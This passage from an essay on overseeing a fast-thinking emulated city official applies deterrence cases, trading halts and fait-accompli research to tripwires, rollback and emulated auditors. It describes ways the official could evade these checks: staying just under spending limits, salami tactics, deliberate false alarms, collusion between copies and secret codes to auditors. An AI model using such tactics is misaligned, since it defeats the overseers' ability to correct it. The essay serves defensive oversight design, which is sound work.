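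Reiter and Poast's best evidence comes from Korea. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin in March 1949 to support an invasion of the South, Stalin's first question was how many American troops were there. Kim told him up to 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be quick so that the Americans would "not have time to come to their senses". Reiter and Poast conclude that a force deters when it is large enough to reduce the attacker's chance of a quick victory.

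The troop reduction may not have been enough to cause the invasion. The United States intervened within days and, after three years of war, restored roughly the old border. The small force failed to deter the invasion even though the response Stalin feared did come. Overseers could likewise fail to deter an official that doubts their resolve or expects to finish before they can respond.

West Berlin is also a weaker precedent than it seemed in 1966. According to Reiter and Poast, archives opened since then show that neither Stalin nor Khrushchev planned to invade the city, so the garrison had no planned attack to deter. The garrison may still have had an effect, since leaders may not bother to discuss an option they all consider too dangerous, but the case isn't a clear success.

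Surveys have tested whether a tripwire would make the public demand a response. Steven Ward and Paul Musgrave asked 1,200 people to compare scenarios in which one country attacked another, and varied 15 details at random. Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018) gives the results.

| Detail of the scenario | Change in support for American intervention |
|---|---|
| A few thousand American troops in the victim country, compared with none | About +3 points |
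| Tens of thousands, compared with none | About +3 points |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | About +5 points |
| Intervention would probably fail, compared with almost certain success | About −15 points |
| Over 10,000 American casualties, compared with several hundred | About −17 points |

The attackers in these scenarios had not killed any American troops, and a tripwire depends on such deaths. Experiments that mentioned deaths found more disapproval of leaders who threatened to act and then backed down. But in *The tripwire effect* (2023), which reports further experiments, Musgrave and Ward still judge the effect far weaker than many analysts assume. Promises made in advance may have a stronger effect. Peace Research Center Prague's *How do military alliances shape support for military interventions globally* describes a six-country experiment in which a formal alliance increased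 support for defending the victim, though less so outside NATO.

A city can avoid much of this dispute because its response need not depend on public anger. The employee who countersigns long leases is a tripwire in Schelling's sense, since the employee can object but must rely on the board to act. A bank that can itself refuse the payment is more like the large force that Reiter and Poast recommend.

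The board may still be tempted to disable its own tripwire. During the Berlin crises of 1958–59 and 1961, American leaders who saw that soldiers' deaths might drag them into a war took steps to make such deaths less likely. A board afraid to stop a popular project may similarly raise the limit just before the official reaches it. The board can guard against this by requiring a full vote and a week's delay for any change that weakens the tripwire.

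### Trading halts

Stock exchanges already use tripwires that halt trading automatically, so nobody needs the courage to order a halt. American exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the present rules, they all stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares, falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. A fall of 13 per cent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts do not apply after 3:25 pm.

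Before 2020 the exchanges had halted the whole market in this way only once, in October 1997. As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the 7 per cent rule stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The halt on the 16th came almost as soon as the market opened. On the first three days the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, and on the fourth it closed above it. Nobody can know how the index would have moved without the halts, but they gave people 15 minutes to read the news and check their orders, and trading then resumed without any negotiation.

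A similar rule worked less well on Chinese exchanges. From 4 January 2016, a 5 per cent fall paused trading for 15 minutes and a 7 per cent fall closed the market for the day. The market reached both limits on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. Many analysts believed that investors had hurried to sell before the second limit stopped them from selling, much as an official might hurry to act before a new safeguard begins.

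The city can keep such a rush from exceeding the limit by having the bank check the total before each commitment takes effect. It can also copy the graduated response. Exceeding $50,000 might freeze new contracts for two hours while a duty officer looks at them, and an attempt to exceed $100,000 might suspend the official until the board meets. The freeze should continue until the officer has replied, even if that takes longer than two hours, because an official at *s* = 60 has five subjective days in those two hours to prepare for the freeze to end.

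### False alarms and deliberate triggering

Most alarms will be false if the official seldom does anything wrong. Suppose it makes 60 decisions a day, of which one in 6,000 is harmful. Suppose also that the tripwire catches 90 per cent of harmful acts but stops 1 per cent of harmless ones. In 100 days the board can expect about 60 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about one alarm in 68 is real. If each freeze costs the city $500, the tripwire is worth having when a harmful act would cost more than about $34,000. At $5,000 a freeze, the harm would have to be about ten times greater. The board can therefore set more sensitive tripwires if freezes are brief and cheap.

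False alarms also make staff careless. After 60 of them, a duty officer may lift the next freeze without reading the contract, and an official can set off harmless alarms on purpose to bring this about. If the tripwire stopped every payment by the city, the official could also exceed its limit on Friday afternoon to block a payment to a contractor it disliked. Similarly, an outsider might send the city false invoices until the bank suspended the official.

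To make deliberate triggering less useful, the board can confine the freeze to the official's own new acts and let other employees make essential payments. It can also require the duty officer to record what set off each alarm before lifting the freeze. If the official causes three alarms in a week, the board might run the official at *s* = 1 until someone has reviewed them all. This would slow an honest official without accusing it of anything.

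An official that knows where a tripwire is also knows how far it can go. A sharp limit leaves fewer of the grey areas that Altman describes, but an official that knows the limit is $50,000 can spend $49,900 every week. Randomly auditing acts below the limit is better than keeping the limit secret, because an honest official would keep crossing a secret limit by accident.

### Why threats seldom reverse a fait accompli

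If the official has already completed an act that the board could still undo, the board could issue an ultimatum telling it to cancel the lease or lose its post. States have had little success with this approach. Onishi (2023), *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as a response to faits accomplis"), a study from Japan's defence ministry research institute, found ten attempts between 1946 and 2001 by one state to make another undo a fait accompli through military threats or pressure. Only one succeeded, compared with a third of all demands backed by military threats or pressure in the same dataset since the Second World War.

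The success was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba. The United States threatened to attack, but it also agreed not to invade Cuba and to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. All nine failures led to fighting. In six of them, including the Falklands and Kuwait, force later restored the earlier situation.

Onishi finds three reasons for the failures, some of which overlap. In five cases the state that had acted did not believe its opponent would use force. Nasser thought Britain was most likely to attack immediately after he nationalised the Suez Canal, and took the later ultimatum for a bluff. In seven cases the state believed it could withstand an attack, often wrongly. In two, success had made retreat politically impossible. Argentina's military rulers planned to land on the Falklands, withdraw and negotiate, but after seeing the celebrations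 at home they declared they would never leave.

The success rate is probably also low because the states that attempt faits accomplis have usually already decided that the other side will not or cannot fight. Onishi found that states had made this calculation beforehand in at least five cases, and later warnings did little to change it.

Ten cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and several were much larger than a disputed lease. But the argument about selection applies well to an emulated official. If it signed a forbidden lease, it has probably concluded that the board would give way, so it would learn little from a threat. A two-day ultimatum would also give it 120 subjective days to prepare a defence. The board should therefore undo the act without waiting for the official to agree, as states did in the retaliatory seizures.

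### What overseers can undo without the official's help

Overseers can void an official's act after it is taken, unlike a state whose rival has occupied an island. If the official's terms of appointment say that a lease longer than five years has no effect without the board's signature, a 99-year lease may never bind the city. Courts differ on how far outsiders must check an official's authority. In 1947 the United States Supreme Court ruled that a federal crop insurer need not pay Idaho farmers whose wheat had failed. The insurer's local agents had told the farmers that the crop qualified, but published regulations excluded it, and the court held that people who deal with the government must find out the limits of its agents' authority. That rule protects public money, but people who acted honestly can lose theirs. A city could treat them more fairly by keeping a public register where a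 contractor can check within a minute whether the official may sign.

Voiding the lease does not recover money the contractor has already spent. The board can require contractors to return payments under a void contract, and can hold back part of each payment until the period for objections has passed. It should also remove any advantage the official gained, because letting the official keep it would reward the act even if the board cancelled the lease. For example, if the lease gave the official control of the parking revenue, the board can send that revenue to another department while it decides what to do.

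Dismissal is the heaviest penalty, but it does not by itself undo what the official has done, and a successor may need weeks to understand 30 unfinished sales. The board can first pause the official, which reduces *s* to zero. This reverses the usual advantage by giving the overseers three days to think while the official has none. For the threat of a pause to be believable, the city needs a current file on every project so that a human deputy can keep the urgent ones going.

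### Restoring an earlier state

Software engineers often recover from a bad change by restoring a copy of the system saved before it, which they call rollback. This works only if they have a complete copy that they know is sound. In January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, accidentally deleted data from the company's main database. Several of the company's backup methods turned out not to have been working. GitLab restored a copy about six hours old, which the engineer happened to have made for another purpose, and lost the changes made since then.

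If the city discovers a false entry on Monday and restores its property records to Friday's version, it loses three days of genuine entries, perhaps 180 decisions, which staff must re-enter from other documents. If the official made its first false entry in March, Friday's version still contains it. The board therefore needs copies that independent employees have checked against deeds and bank statements, and it should store them where the official cannot change them. Staff should practise restoring one every few months.

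An emulation can be rolled back in the same way, but finding a safe copy is harder. If the official began planning at 6 p.m. on Friday and acted at midnight on Sunday, a copy from noon on Saturday already contains 45 subjective days of planning. A copy from before the planning began would still be the same person with the same job and grievance, and might form the plan again. The board must therefore also change whatever prompted the act, by closing the gap in the rules or settling the grievance. Restoring an earlier copy would also erase months of the official's experience, which many people would consider a serious wrong to it. Rolling back the official's memory changes nothing outside it, so the contractor would still hold a signed lease.

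### Auditors at the official's own speed

Emulated auditors could notice and understand an act much sooner than human staff. At *s* = 60, an auditor could do the staff's 18 hours of reading in 18 minutes if it did not have to wait for outside information. It could also read the official's drafts as they appeared, so the board would not face 150 days' worth on Monday morning. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a similar point about the EU's AI Act in *Regulating AI Agents*, arguing that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to intervene in the actions of AI agents.

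Faster reading alone would reduce *R* only from 72 hours to about 48, because convening, deciding and carrying out the decision would take as long as before. To prevent the demolition, the auditor would also need the power to pause acts. If it had only that power, a mistaken or disloyal auditor could delay the city's business but could not approve a lease or spend money. Alternatively, a legal limit on emulation speed would let human auditors keep up, if overseers could verify that officials obeyed it.

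Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives good reasons not to appoint a copy of the official to audit the official, even though the copy would already know the work. He expects competition to favour groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Copies of one saved state begin with the same motives and loyalties, and frequently replacing them with fresh copies can keep those motives from drifting apart. Such a group could coordinate without contracts or laws. A copy acting as auditor might therefore regard the official's plan as its own and hide it from the board.

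The same features could make auditors more trustworthy if their loyalties were good. Shulman suggests testing a copy's loyalty by staging situations and by observing its software directly. An auditor that passed could work a short shift and then be replaced by a fresh copy of the tested state. At *s* = 60, an eight-hour shift lasts 20 subjective days, which limits how far the auditor's views can change. But a fresh copy remembers nothing of the previous shift and would miss salami tactics spread over several weeks. It would need notes from its predecessors, and human staff should read those notes in case one auditor uses them to win over the next.

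Hanson doubts that shared loyalty is so easy to maintain. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he argues that parts of a large system develop different values as they adapt to different work, and that detecting and removing these differences may take substantial resources. He also expects that constantly returning to one saved mind would reduce innovation, because copies could not easily combine what each had learned. If he is right, a copy of the official is less likely to remain its accomplice, but an auditor is also more likely to change after the board tests it. The board therefore has reason to use short shifts and repeated tests whether Hanson or Shulman is right about large groups.

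Shulman's proposal for rival states offers a better way to choose auditors. Each state would contribute copies from its own lineage (all descended from one original person) to a joint monitoring team. Any member could raise an alarm independently, and the team's messages would be short and public to make secret codes harder to use. A city could likewise have two bodies each choose an auditor, emulated from different people, and let either auditor pause the official. If each auditor independently missed a fifth of serious problems, together they would miss 4 per cent. Auditors with similar training would miss more.

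Somebody must still check the auditors, and another layer of emulations would need checking too. Human overseers can do part of this checking slowly because the auditors have so little power. They can test the auditors with planted violations, as they test the engineer with flawed proposals, provided the official has no private way to tell an auditor which violations are real. They can also investigate a random sample of the acts that the auditors passed, using documents obtained directly from banks and contractors. Shulman warns that loyal copies could serve as police for a permanent tyranny as easily as for a liberal constitution, so no one person should hold the power to choose, copy and reset the auditors.

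### Rehearsing the response

A board can only guess at *R* if it has never timed its response. To measure it, an observer can put a harmless test act, such as an unauthorised one-dollar payment to an account the city controls, in the official's real log, with a sealed description of what the act represents. Only the observer knows the date. The people involved respond as they normally would, and the observer records when each stage ends.

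| Stage | Ends when |
|---|---|
| Noticing | Somebody opens the log entry and recognises that it needs attention |
| Understanding | Staff write down what the official did, and the description matches the sealed one |
| Convening | Enough members to make a decision are present |
| Deciding | The board records an order |
| Carrying out | The bank or contractor confirms that it has stopped |

The observer should also time *R* as a whole, because the stages may overlap, and adding their times would then overstate *R*. An incorrect description should count as a failure to understand, even if it arrives quickly, because a board relying on it might stop the wrong act.

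Suppose six tests take 51, 60, 66, 72, 90 and 144 hours. With a 96-hour hold, the board would have missed the deadline in the longest test, even though the average is only 80.5 hours. Some tests should therefore fall on holidays and during other crises. Even 20 successes in a row would not prove much, because a system that failed 14 per cent of the time would have about a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 20.

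These tests measure an ordinary response, but not the response to a fast mind that has studied the overseers. One untested design, proposed here, would give the team playing the official 60 days to prepare for a one-day exercise, which is as much preparation as an official at *s* = 60 could do in a day. The team would receive the rules, the board's calendar and records of its past decisions, but no news after preparation begins, since the real official would hear only one day's news in that time. The overseers would know only that the exercise will happen some time within a three-month period.

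A flaw in this design is that the team thinks at human speed during the exercise itself. Referees can partly correct this by stopping the exercise after every six hours and giving the team 15 days before it resumes. The overseers would have to leave the exercise at each break and avoid discussing it, which is a lot to ask, so a board might do this only for the most dangerous acts. A team working for 60 days also differs from one person thinking for 60 days, because its members may have more varied ideas but won't build on one another's thoughts as easily as one person builds on their own.

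The referees should decide in advance which results they can overrule, so that they don't rewrite the rules midway as the control group did in Millennium Challenge 2002. They should also keep the plans the team considered but did not use. A team that spends two months looking for gaps in the rules will probably find several, and the board can close them even if it wins the exercise.

### The city's official with every safeguard in place

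At midnight on Sunday, the official signs twelve contracts that it describes as repairs to an old depot. Each is worth $4,800, which is below the $5,000 limit for acts it can take immediately. Together, the contracts would strip off the depot's roof. The crew is due at six, and by ten the building will be beyond repair, so *W* is ten hours.

The eleventh contract would bring the week's total to $52,800, and the bank refuses it. The first ten contracts cover most of the roof, so the refusal alone doesn't save the depot. But it alerts an auditor, which reads all twelve contracts and the official's drafts and recognises that together they amount to a demolition. A second auditor, emulated from a different person, checks the reasoning. The two auditors pause the official and send the contractor a stop order, which the contractor's night desk confirms at 00:40.

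| Stage | Original response | With tripwires and auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 6 hours | 1 minute |
| Understanding | 18 hours | 20 minutes |
| Convening | 24 hours | None |
| Deciding | 12 hours | 4 minutes |
| Carrying out | 12 hours | 15 minutes |
| Total (*R*) | 72 hours | 40 minutes |

The board now has nine hours and 20 minutes to spare before the point of no return, when previously it would have been 62 hours late. It still takes until the end of Wednesday to decide, but the roof is intact and the official experiences none of that time. The board voids the contracts, pays the crew for a lost morning and requires the official to submit the demolition properly, with a 96-hour hold and an engineer's signature. These figures are invented, and the quickest stages depend on auditors that do not exist. Even without them, a duty officer with the power to stop work would have saved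 the building by answering the bank's alert within an hour, provided the contractor answered its telephone before six.

The board should decide before the appointment what would count as failure. A single irreversible loss counts, and so does any rehearsal in which *R* exceeds *W*, even if the real official has never misbehaved. The arrangement also fails if the board learns from a tenant or a bank of an act its auditors should have reported, or if it stops an act in time but then lets it through by missing its own deadline. Stopping too much can also be a failure, for example if a freeze delays an urgent payment to a hospital. After a failure, the official should lose the power to perform that kind of act alone until the board has found the cause and passed a new rehearsal.
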